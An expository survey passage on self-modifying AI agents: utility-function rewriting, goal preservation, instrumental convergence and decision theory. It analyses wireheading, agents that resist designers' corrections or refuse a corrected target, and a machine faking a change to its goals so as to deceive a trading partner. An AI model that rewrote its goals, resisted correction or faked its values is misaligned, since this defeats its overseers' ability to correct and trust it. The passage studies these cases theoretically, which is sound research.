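Everitt and colleagues aim to show that every optimal policy is safe. In one version of their model, each action includes a choice of the next policy. In another, each action includes a choice of the next utility function, and the agent then acts optimally by that function. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so with a discount rate of γ, total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

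To put a value on an action, such an agent needs a utility function to score the future and a prediction of who will be acting in it. Write *h* for the history so far, *a* for an action that includes a modification, and h′ for the history after the next percept, which is whatever the agent perceives. The three possibilities that Everitt and colleagues consider are:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)]

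Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ · V(π_next, h′)]

E is the average over possible percepts, and V is the value of continuing with the policy in brackets. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. The other two score the whole future with the utility function they have when they decide. The ignorant agent expects its current policy to choose all its later actions, even if it has just replaced that policy, whereas the realistic agent expects the replacement to choose them.

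Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for making legal moves and winning. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command changes the agent's utility function to "return 1", which gives the maximum utility whatever happens on the board.

Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.6 a step. The value of honest play is then 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. After the rewrite, the agent has no reason to win and plays any legal moves it likes, which would have earned 0.2 a step under the old function, for a value of 2. The new function gives it 1 a step, for a value of 10. Counting from the first step after the decision, the three agents value their options as follows:

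| Agent | Utility function used | Policy expected | Value of staying the same | Value of "return 1" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Current | 6 | 10 | Changes |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 6 | 2 | Refuses |

If the ignorant agent happens to type the command, it still expects 6 but gets 2. The hedonistic agent also gets only 2 by its original utility function, but it no longer uses that function.

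Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. In Theorem 14, they show that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to install "return 1", because no policy can score more than 1 at any step, and the rewritten agent scores 1 at every step. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts that its chess will get worse, because it will also score that chess at 1. In the worst case, such an agent might then care only about surviving to keep getting its scores, and be hard to stop. Or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down.

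The ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two courses of action that differ only in a modification (Theorem 15). This is because its formula doesn't depend on which policy it has installed, provided that its utility function, its beliefs and the available policies all ignore past modifications. This indifference gives the agent no motive to change itself, but also no reason to avoid damaging itself. A Mars rover with this defect might drive into a rock and break its computer while expecting to carry on as normal. Everitt and colleagues think agents whose designers treated them as separate from the world will typically have this problem.

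Theorem 16 covers the realistic agent in the version of the model where actions choose policies. If its first policy, π₁, is optimal by its first utility function, u₁, then every later policy π_t will satisfy

Q(h, π_t(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

at every history *h* that the agent reaches, with both sides scored by u₁. In other words, whatever policy the agent has adopted by then, its next action is as good by the original standard as the one its original policy would have chosen.

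The proof is by induction on time steps. The first action is optimal by assumption. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would make a mistake after some percept. The model gives every percept a probability above zero, so this mistake lowers the successor's expected value below that of π₁. Installing π₁ would therefore be better, so an agent that acts optimally will not install the flawed successor. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

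Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found a simpler proof, but it gives the equality only with probability one. They say the stronger statement has counterexamples. Those must involve percepts with zero probability, and the definitions in both papers exclude such percepts.

Everitt and colleagues define an agent's performance as its expected utility according to u₁, calculated with a correct prediction of its future behaviour. The realistic agent maximises this quantity, so they call its good performance "nearly tautological". Theorem 16 also shows that the good behaviour persists through any sequence of modifications the agent chooses, however it breaks ties. The result applies only if an agent values its future in the realistic way, and it doesn't establish whether a given AI system does.

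### What the realistic agent keeps

Theorem 16 doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps u₁. Suppose the diamond machine can replace its utility function with one that values only doing what a diamond-maker would do. Its successor would act the same way, so a realistic agent is indifferent to the change, and whether it makes the change depends on how it breaks ties. The change meets the theorem's standard, even though the new utility function assigns no value to diamonds obtained in any other way.

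The guarantee also covers only situations that can follow from the actions the agent actually takes. These include every percept that might follow those actions, so if the machine's best plan is to send a truck to the first mine, its successor must respond well to a report that the mine has flooded, however unlikely that report is. But the successor may respond badly in situations that would arise only after some other action. If the best plan never sends a truck to the second mine, the successor could be programmed to drive any truck it finds there into the river. This does no harm in the model, but in a real machine a wiring fault might send a truck to the second mine anyway.

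So under this theory, an agent that modifies itself still acts optimally by its first utility function in the situations that its own choices can lead to. The utility function's code can change, and so can its ranking of some outcomes.

### What the theorems assume

In these models, a utility function takes a history of actions and percepts and returns a number, so it depends on the world only through the agent's percepts. The chess agent could therefore keep u₁ unchanged but cheat by rewriting the chessboard program to always report a win. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule this out.

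Hibbard's remedy was to have the agent learn a model of its environment and to define utility on that model. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can directly observe a variable that changes at most once every four steps, and it scores a point whenever it predicts the variable correctly. If it observes the variable, it can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it does not tamper with its sensor. Hibbard offers this as an example rather than a general proof. The result also depends on the environment being partly unpredictable, because an agent that could work out everything in advance would lose nothing by falsifying its observations.

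Everitt and colleagues also assume that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs depend on past modifications. Since the utility function doesn't depend on them, designers don't have to penalise self-modification to prevent the harmful kind, and the agent is free to install harmless improvements. The assumption about beliefs means that the environment can't respond to the agent's code. This excludes the carbon seller who inspects the diamond machine's code, as does Hibbard's assumption that the environment can't read the program. The theorems therefore leave out the cases where an agent gains by changing its goals, rather than refuting them. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) instead defined a measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes and can modify.

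The agent's prior is also fixed. The agent learns by updating on percepts, but it judges every possible successor by its own current beliefs, even a successor that would act on different beliefs. If the agent's current beliefs are wrong, it may approve a change that turns out badly. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each modification would do to it, and they list relaxing this assumption as an important next step.

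Some problems remain even if we accept the assumptions. Many learning agents occasionally try random actions in case they discover something better. If a realistic agent's current beliefs imply that this exploration wastes utility, it may rewrite itself to stop exploring, and then never find out that those beliefs were mistaken. For similar reasons, it may resist its designers' corrections or stop learning what to value.

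The last big assumption is that the agent always finds the best option without spending any time on the search. This is also the model's biggest difference from the Gödel machine, whose computation takes time.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Tětek and colleagues kept the model but let the agent be slightly wrong. One of their agents, an ε-optimiser, may choose a course whose expected value is up to ε below the best available. They proved that after t steps of possible self-modification, its successor's behaviour can on average be worse than the original policy's by as much as

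min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

but no more. The second term is simply everything there is to lose. The first grows exponentially with time because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ that begins at step t reduces the value seen from the first step by only γ^(t−1) · δ. The agent can overlook anything smaller than ε, so it can overlook a loss at step t of up to ε/γ^(t−1).

With a discount rate of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, the limit reaches the full 10 at step 45. For instance, a diamond machine could install a chain of successors that work perfectly for 44 steps and then permanently stop making diamonds. Measured from the first step, the loss is 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error, but measured from step 45 it is the full 10. With a lower discount rate, this can happen sooner.

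Someone who cares only about value discounted from the first step has lost less than 0.1 and has no reason to object. Tětek and colleagues are concerned about designers who care about the distant future but use discounting to make the calculations manageable.

It is less clear how much of the damage comes from self-modification, because a single fixed policy could also work for 44 steps and then stop, and its value measured from the first step would be the same. Tětek and colleagues compare their self-modifier with an agent that stays within ε of the best option in every situation it meets. If that fairly describes an agent that can't rewrite itself, self-modification matters, because the ability to install a worse successor removes the ε limit that would otherwise hold at every step.

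Errors in an agent's utility function, beliefs or discount rate don't build up in this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, then with the same discount rate it can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, whether or not it can modify itself. The losses from errors in its beliefs or discount rate are also bounded, but they can be larger. For example, with an error of 0.01 in the probabilities of the next percept, the agent can lose up to about 1.65. In all these cases the agent never installs a successor that is worse by its own slightly mistaken standard, so the error stays the same size.

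These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every imperfect agent will decline so fast. An agent might not be able to protect itself by knowing its own error rate, because it might make the same errors when reasoning about them. Still, in this model, slightly careless planning is more dangerous over a long series of rewrites than a slightly wrong goal, which is the opposite of what one might expect.

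### Useful changes that destroy the ability to learn

An agent can also keep its utility function but end up with inaccurate beliefs. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that modifies itself whenever it can prove that the change will immediately increase its utility, measured on the limited evidence it has. This utility might depend, for example, on how well the agent's predictions fit its data.

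One of their examples, about polynomials, adapts easily to diamonds. Suppose the machine uses the results of 20 test drillings to predict which places along a line of rock contain diamonds. It calculates a polynomial of the position and predicts diamonds wherever the value is positive. A polynomial of degree 1 can switch between "diamonds" and "no diamonds" only once along the line. Each extra degree allows one more switch, so the machine can often improve its fit by raising the degree. At degree 19, a polynomial can match any possible results from the 20 drillings, even ones decided by coin tosses, so a perfect fit gives the machine no information about the rest of the rock.

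Learning theory measures this flexibility by the VC dimension of a family of prediction rules, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner with enough examples will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever the source of the examples. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a fixed limit on the VC dimension of all the rules it could reach by modifying itself, taken together. There is no such limit if every increase in the polynomials' degree looks useful and nothing stops the increases.

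One proposal is that an agent should accept a change only if the change improves predictions on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the flexibility of the family of rules below a maximum that depends on the amount of data.

The agent loses a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. It may still learn well from the data it meets, and the proof assumes that the source never changes. The agent in the proof is also more short-sighted than a Gödel machine, which compares whole futures and would count the harm from bad predictions later, provided it could prove something about them. Systems that people build can rarely prove such things. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces proof with benchmark tests of each change to its code. Self-improving agents are now moving from research prototypes into deployed systems, according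 to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), so the short-sighted case may be the more relevant one.

The same three researchers later argued in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) that a self-modifying agent could stay competent while losing its ability to learn from human correction.

### The verdict on the five changes

The Gödel machine and the realistic agent mostly agree about the diamond machine's five offers, but they differ where computing time or the environment's reaction matters:

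| Change | Gödel machine | Realistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faster planner | Accepts if it can prove that the gain exceeds the cost | Has nothing to gain |
| 2. Rescaled utility | Declines, since there is no gain | Indifferent |
| 3. Added requirement | Refuses unless it can prove that accepting yields more diamonds | Refuses if its actions would get worse by the old function |
| 4. New physics | Has no rule for translating *u* | Outside the model |
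| 5. Corrected target | Refuses | Refuses |

The realistic agent gains nothing from a faster planner because it already finds the best plan instantly. Schmidhuber also describes a version of the Gödel machine that accepts any change it can prove is no worse than staying the same. That machine could install the rescaled utility 2*u* + 3 if doing so had no downside. The agent defined by Everitt and colleagues would be equally indifferent to a rescaling, but its utilities would have to stay between 0 and 1.

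The realistic agent is also indifferent to the added requirement if the best plans are always quiet. Only the Gödel machine can take the carbon seller into account, and only if its axioms describe how the seller will react to its code.

The effect of the new physics depends largely on what the original utility function *u* counts. If *u* counts signals from a diamond detector, the realistic agent can learn nuclear physics without changing *u*, because the new theory only changes its predictions about the detector. But its goal is then about signals rather than diamonds. If *u* counts carbon atoms, the model doesn't apply, because its utility functions are defined only over actions and percepts. A Gödel machine can replace its axioms with theorems that follow from them, but if atoms are indivisible under those axioms, nuclear physics will not follow.

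Both agents refuse the corrected target, as Omohundro's argument implies. The realistic agent treats the evidence that its designers wanted gems as another percept. This evidence changes what the agent expects its designers to do next, but it doesn't change how *u* scores the result unless *u* already depended on what the designers meant.

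## Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

The agents in the last section refuse harmful changes to their goals because their designers made them judge every change by their present utility function. Omohundro and Bostrom meant their claim to hold for almost any intelligent agent. For that to be true, giving up a goal would have to be irrational in some way. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it is not irrational.

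### The timing problem

Their argument relies on a distinction between means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality, which is choosing the ends themselves on the basis of reasons. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* shows how someone could have the first without the second. A madman wants above all to start a nuclear war, and he knows that he will start one if and only if he decides to press a certain button. If he decides to press it, his intentions fit together perfectly, so anyone who calls him irrational must be criticising his end.

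Omohundro and Bostrom can appeal only to means-rationality. They want to predict the behaviour of agents that might have almost any final goal, so they can't assume those agents choose their goals for good reasons. An ends-rational agent might also decide its goal was pointless and drop it.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
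2. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it.
3. From then on, means-rationality doesn't require the agent to do anything for that goal.
4. Before then, the agent had not yet failed at the goal.
5. So at no moment does the agent breach the requirement by dropping the goal.

In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer has the goal, and she leaves the wall half painted. According to Southan and colleagues, she was never means-irrational. By the same reasoning, the diamond machine could switch to paperclips, or to gems, without being means-irrational.

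Southan and colleagues concede that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by Sharadin, sets out the widely accepted view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. On this view, a machine that values diamonds normally has an instrumental reason to go on valuing them. Southan and colleagues deny only that stopping would be irrational. They don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals, and an agent might keep a goal for some other reason, such as being unable to change its own code.

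### Judging the decision

Critics reply that Marian makes her mistake while she still has the goal. On the first day she wants the wall to end up blue, knows that it won't unless she presses the button, and chooses not to press it. If she had thrown away her only brush instead, even Southan and colleagues would call her means-irrational, because she would have deprived herself of something she needed later.

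They answer that the goal itself is an exception. If Marian throws away the brush, on the second day she will fail at a goal she still has, but if she loses the goal, she will never fail at a goal she has at the time. However, means-irrationality doesn't consist in failing. If Marian threw away her brush and a neighbour happened to bring another, she would finish the wall, but throwing the brush away would still have been irrational.

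An exact statement of the requirement supports the critics, up to a point. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* quotes a version by the philosopher John Broome. Slightly simplified, rationality requires that if, at time t, a person

- intends an end e,
- believes that e won't happen without m, and
- believes that m won't happen unless she then intends it,

then she intends m at t. Every condition concerns the same time. Let e be a blue wall and m be pressing the button. On the first day, Marian meets all three conditions and doesn't intend to press, so she breaks the rule that day.

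However, she could have complied with the rule either by deciding to press the button or by ceasing to intend that the wall be blue. If she had dropped the goal immediately, she would never have had the end without intending the means. Broome's rule therefore forbids keeping a goal while knowingly letting it lapse later, but it doesn't forbid giving the goal up at once, so a narrower version of the timing problem remains.

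A machine probably could not use this loophole. A person can perhaps just stop wanting something, but a machine that modifies itself has to choose the rewrite from among its possible actions, and it uses its old utility function to choose.

### Scoring a future without the goal

The critics' other reply restates Omohundro's argument as a description of how such a machine works, with no principle about what rational agents ought to do. In an example from *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a paperclip maximiser considers switching to ecosystem preservation and rejects the switch for the same reason it rejects any other plan that yields fewer paperclips. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a stronger claim, that such an agent will never choose an action it expects to alter its utility function. "Never" is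 too strong, since some alterations do no harm and a few help.

The realistic agent from the last section works this way. One could instead try to build the timing problem into an agent by making it count failures only while it has the goal. Suppose a diamond machine will miss 50 diamonds it could have made, even if it works hard. It will count 50 failures if it keeps its goal and none if it drops it, so it would prefer to drop the goal, not just be free to. If it instead counted only the diamonds it made while it had the goal, it would keep the goal, since dropping it would leave nothing more to count. The idea that a goal matters only while one has it therefore doesn't determine whether an agent will keep its goal.

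Southan and colleagues make a claim about what rationality permits, so they don't offer a formula of this kind. They could accept that the realistic agent will keep its goal, but reply that it has more than a goal and means-rationality, because it also cares about times when it will no longer have the goal. Some human goals don't come with this further concern. A thirsty person wants a drink but usually wouldn't mind if the thirst went away. By contrast, a parent who wants a child to be safe would mind losing that desire, since the child would then be in more danger.

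The dispute is mostly about what counts as having a goal. If having a goal means judging the whole future by it, as a parent does, then an agent that drops it for no benefit makes an ordinary mistake in maximising expected utility. If having a goal can be like being thirsty, means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep it. The remaining disagreement about rationality concerns cases like Marian's, where the critics seem to be right.

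The timing problem is a difficulty for anyone who wants to infer that an agent will protect its goals just because it is intelligent. That inference needs a further premise about what kind of goals the agent has. The problem changes nothing for someone who has deliberately built a realistic agent.

The argument that rationality requires keeping a goal also needs a premise about how many goals the agent has. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, and that what serves one of them may not serve the whole set. Thorstad is discussing self-preservation, but the same is true of preserving a goal. A machine that wanted diamonds and also wanted to respect its designers' wishes might let them remove its desire for diamonds.

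### When the present goal recommends a change

Even an agent that judges everything by its present utility function will sometimes do best by replacing it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give three conditions that they think cover most such cases:

1. The agent expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it changes that function.
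2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

One of their examples involves a promise to someone called Alice. To add illustrative numbers, suppose Alice has enough carbon for 100 diamonds, and delivering it would cost her $10. In return, the diamond machine promises to do a job for her afterwards. The job is worth $30 to Alice but would use energy that could have made 30 of the diamonds. Once the machine has the carbon, it can make 70 diamonds and do the job, or make 100 and break its promise. It prefers to make 100. Alice foresees this and keeps her carbon, so the machine makes no diamonds.

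Now suppose the machine first adds a term to its utility function that subtracts 50 points for a broken promise. After the delivery, doing the job scores 70 and skipping it scores 100 − 50 = 50, so the machine does the job, as it would with any penalty above 30. If Alice can see the new term, she delivers. The machine then makes 70 diamonds instead of none, so the change scores higher under its original utility function.

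Alice doesn't have to be certain that the change is real. If she gives it a probability of q, delivering the carbon is worth 30q − 10 dollars to her, so she delivers whenever q is above one third. This gives the machine an incentive to fake the change, because it would get all 100 diamonds if the fake convinced her. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and expect agents that want to be trusted to make their utility functions easier to read.

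The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a more general change of this kind, in which an agent alters its goals so that it always honours contracts. But a general commitment to honesty can backfire. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid only the surrounding fields if they can't tell. An agent that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If a destroyed castle is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 20, the honest agent loses 50 on average, while a known liar always loses 20.

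Changing one's goals can also help in bargaining. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100, or both get nothing. If one changes itself to prefer getting nothing to getting less than $80, and the other can see this, the other will probably accept $20. But if both change themselves in this way, they both get nothing.

Suppose two unmodified agents would get $50 each. Whichever agent first modifies itself to demand $80, in full view of the other, gets the $80. If they decide at the same time, each wants to install the demand only if the other doesn't. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each installs it with probability 0.6 and expects $32, so both would be better off if neither could change its goals.

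In one case, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it, so it visibly changes its utility function so that it hates green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal in any environment. The better an agent understands game theory, the more useful changes to its goal it will find, so its final goal depends on its intelligence. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have no such reason to change its goal. At the other extreme, Miller and colleagues predict that agents competing for survival would give up nearly all of their original goals to influence one another. This prediction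 is more speculative because it assumes that the agents have the same technology and can't agree to limit the competition.

### One change after another

A change of goal that serves the original goal can make possible a later change that doesn't. Suppose the diamond machine forms an alliance with a machine that values only rubies. To earn each other's trust, both adopt a utility function that gives half a point for each diamond or ruby. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful agent that loves rubies, hates diamonds and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 100 diamonds and 100 rubies, and surrender would leave no diamonds and 300 rubies. By the shared function, war scores 100 and surrender scores 150, so they surrender. The original diamond machine would have scored war at 100 and surrender at zero.

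This is adapted from a story about paperclips and thumbtacks by Miller and colleagues. They propose that the agent's first new utility function include a huge penalty for any later change that would make things worse by the original one. If the agent does the same every time, it will change again only when the change makes things no worse by any of its past utility functions. A realistic agent would consider the risk of harmful later changes before making the first one, but only for encounters it thought possible.

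The original agent might also hide a program that restores its old utility function after a while. Its successor wouldn't want that to happen, so it would have to search its own code for such programs. Its allies would also worry about the old goals returning, so changing goals is less useful for gaining their trust.

### Whether arbitrary desires favour keeping them

These cases show that an agent's goal can give it reason to adopt a different one, but not how often this would happen. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. Sia's desires assign a number to each way the world could turn out, and Gallow treats these numbers as random. The numbers all have the same expected value, each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and learning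 some of them gives no information about the rest. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in a single choice between two.

The result is different when Sia has to decide whether to keep her desires before making another choice. Suppose she will later choose between A and B, cares only about which one she gets, and will certainly choose B if she changes her desires. There is a 50% chance that she now prefers A, in which case she keeps her desires. Otherwise she prefers B and will get it either way, so she is indifferent. She therefore never prefers to change her desires in this case.

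Gallow also considers a version in which Sia may care about the change itself. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever she prefers of A and B, with her old desires intact, while changing them gets her B with her new desires. Gallow shows that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the values she assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is two thirds. With nine later options instead of two, it would be nine tenths.

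The odds favor Sia keeping her desires because her later self will then choose whatever she now prefers, whereas if she changes them, her later choice will no longer depend on her current preferences. If keeping her desires left her with only one possible outcome, the odds would be even.

It is a little odd to assume that how much Sia likes B with her old desires is unrelated to how much she likes B with new ones. A machine that wants diamonds to exist will like an outcome with many diamonds whether its desires change or not. Its situation is closer to the first version, where no desires favour the change.

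Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that almost any agent would pursue, and finds no similar bias towards self-preservation or acquiring resources. But Gallow doesn't claim that desire preservation is likely in general, because that would require knowing which decisions a superintelligence will face. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want to press the right one instead, so she can't act on her goal without changing it.

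The analysis can't refute Southan and colleagues, because it assumes that Sia judges later outcomes by her present desires. It also assumes that she can't control her later choices in any other way. Gallow calls such an agent "sophisticated" because it predicts what its later self will want to do and plans around that. A "resolute" agent chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it would later prefer to do something else.

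A resolute Sia could change her desires and still choose A, so all four outcomes would be open to her. If the numbers for those outcomes came from the same distribution, she would be just as likely to change her desires as to keep them. A resolute diamond machine could also make its deal with Alice without adding anything to its utility function. It would plan to do the job and then do it, even though skipping it would by then yield 30 more diamonds. Alice would still need some way to tell that the machine was resolute.

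## Reflective consistency and reflective stability

The resolute and sophisticated versions of the diamond machine have the same utility function but act differently because they have different decision rules. A decision rule is the procedure for choosing an action based on an agent's utility function and beliefs. An agent that can rewrite itself can rewrite this procedure too. Research on reflective consistency and reflective stability is mostly about whether an agent would keep its decision rule, with its utility function held fixed.

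### How usage varies

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes it had a different one. He knew of no formal way to compare decision algorithms in general, so he could show inconsistency only in particular problems.

Arbital's *Reflective stability* distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building another agent of its own kind. It is reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that are like it in that respect. The two properties differ when the agent has more than one acceptable option. For example, the diamond machine is indifferent between keeping *u* and replacing it with 2*u* + 3, so it approves of both. It is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable with respect to the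 exact code of its utility function.

Other works use these terms differently. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, calls a property "reflectively consistent" if agents that have it choose only successors that share it. The other Arbital entry would call such a property stable. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call a decision theory "unstable under reflection" if it recommends its own replacement, which is inconsistency in the 2010 sense. Demski and colleagues say that a property tiles if agents that have it are not motivated to change it. The exact code of *u* therefore tiles even though it isn't stable, because an agent that is indifferent to changing the code has no motive to change it.

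### The satisficer

A maximiser takes the best option it can find, while a satisficer takes any option that is good enough. Suppose a diamond satisficer accepts any action from which it expects at least 9 diamonds. It will approve of building another satisficer that it expects to make 9, but also of building a maximiser, which would make at least as many. So the satisficer is consistent but not stable. The maximiser values diamonds in the same way and differs only in its decision rule.

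*Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a self-improving satisficer may well turn itself into a maximiser, because this can be easier than working out a complicated plan of its own.

One reader of that post described a game in which a satisficer would choose not to remain a satisficer. In a version with diamonds, the machine tosses a coin and gets 8 diamonds if it loses. If it wins, someone offers it 9, and then 10 if it turns down the 9. A satisficer that accepts the first good-enough offer will take the 9, so before the toss it expects 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximiser would hold out for the 10, so it expects 9. Only the maximiser meets the threshold, so in this game the satisficer isn't even consistent.

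Another reader objected that the threshold belongs in the utility function. If a tenth diamond is worth nothing to the machine, both strategies are worth 8.5 and it has no reason to change. But that machine is a maximiser with a different utility function. Whether a satisficer would replace itself therefore depends on whether the threshold of 9 is part of its goal or its decision rule.

A satisficer of the first kind may not keep its utility function either. Once it has 9 diamonds safely in a vault, it will approve of any successor that leaves them alone, including one that values only paperclips. Omohundro's argument for goal preservation doesn't apply here, because it assumes an agent that minds every loss.

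### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if it still prefers to carry out the plan it preferred at the start, in each situation the plan covers. The machine that planned to wait for 15 diamonds and then took 10, because of how it discounted delays, was dynamically inconsistent.

Yudkowsky argues that every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes its future algorithm would decide differently. But an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent. In one of his examples, a predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it believes the agent will choose between boxes by alphabetical order. An agent that maximises expected utility would gain by rewriting itself to choose alphabetically on that occasion. Yudkowsky doesn't count this as dynamic inconsistency, or as a defect in the agent, because the predictor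 is rewarding a way of thinking. He therefore limits the test to problems whose outcome depends only on what an agent decides or would decide, however it reaches the decision.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this type, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The usual prizes are $1,000 and $1 million, but suppose they are 1 diamond and 1,000 diamonds. A predictor with an excellent record offers the machine a transparent box holding 1 diamond and an opaque box. The machine can take both boxes or only the opaque one. If the predictor predicted that the machine would take only the opaque box, it has already put 1,000 diamonds there. Otherwise it has left that box empty.

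Causal decision theory (CDT) rates each action by what it would cause. In a diagram of causes and effects, it removes the links leading into the action, sets the action to the option being considered and works out what follows. The machine's choice can't affect a prediction the predictor has already made, so taking both boxes gets it one more diamond whatever the opaque box contains. The machine therefore takes both boxes. The predictor foresaw this, so the machine gets 1 diamond.

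Now suppose the machine thinks about the problem the day before the prediction. If it keeps its rule, it will get 1 diamond. If it rewrites itself to take only the opaque box, that change will cause the predictor to fill the box, and the machine will get 1,000. CDT therefore recommends that the machine stop using CDT for this problem.

This doesn't require a perfect predictor. If the predictor predicts either kind of agent correctly with probability *q*, the rewritten machine gets 1,000*q* diamonds on average and the original gets 1,000(1 − *q*) + 1. The rewrite is better whenever *q* is above 0.5005. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about ordinary life, using Derek Parfit's example of a traveller stranded in the desert who promises a driver a reward for a lift home. If the traveller's face shows even slightly whether he will pay, his disposition affects his chance of getting the lift as well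 as what he does afterwards.

The rewrite doesn't change how the machine responds to predictions based on its original code, though. Suppose another predictor copied that code yesterday and has already used it to predict what any successor will do. According to CDT, today's rewrite can't affect that prediction, so a successor will get one more diamond by taking both boxes. The machine therefore builds a successor that takes one box if the prediction came from examining the successor, and takes both if it came from examining the original machine. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this successor and adds that any agents it builds will have the same cut-off date.

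This exception can be expensive. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has an agent's original code and a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. An agent whose original code would lead it to make this change is safe, because the researcher can predict the rewrite from that code. But CDT treats the prediction as independent of the rewrite. If the agent is sure that the researcher expects it to pay, it concludes that the virus is coming anyway and that refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

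The main rival to CDT is evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. It recommends taking one box, but it has a similar problem. In an example from Yudkowsky, people in a trial have an even chance of drinking either of two sodas. One gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and they will receive $1 million for drinking it. The other gives them an unconscious desire for vanilla and no money. Eating vanilla earns an extra $1,000. In the past, 90% of people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

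When the ice cream arrives, the evidential agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate. But a commitment made before drinking the soda would be no evidence about which soda it gets. Before drinking, the agent therefore values chocolate at $500,000 and vanilla at $501,000, and would rather commit to eating vanilla.

Philosophers disagree about whether such conflicts count against a theory. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), one would expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. The same paper reports that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept temporal inconsistency as rational. In a dialogue by Joyce that Yudkowsky quotes, Rachel takes the $1,000 in a version of Newcomb's problem and admits she wishes she were more like Irene, who refused it and became rich. But Rachel says she envies Irene's options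 and doesn't endorse her choice.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes the conflict without mentioning self-modification. It calls taking one box the best policy *ex ante*, meaning the one an agent would have wanted to commit to before the problem began. Rachel could agree with that too. The disagreement over whether the agent's old rule was rational matters little for predicting what a self-modifying machine will do, because a machine that uses causal decision theory and foresees the problem will rewrite itself either way.

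### Counterfactual mugging

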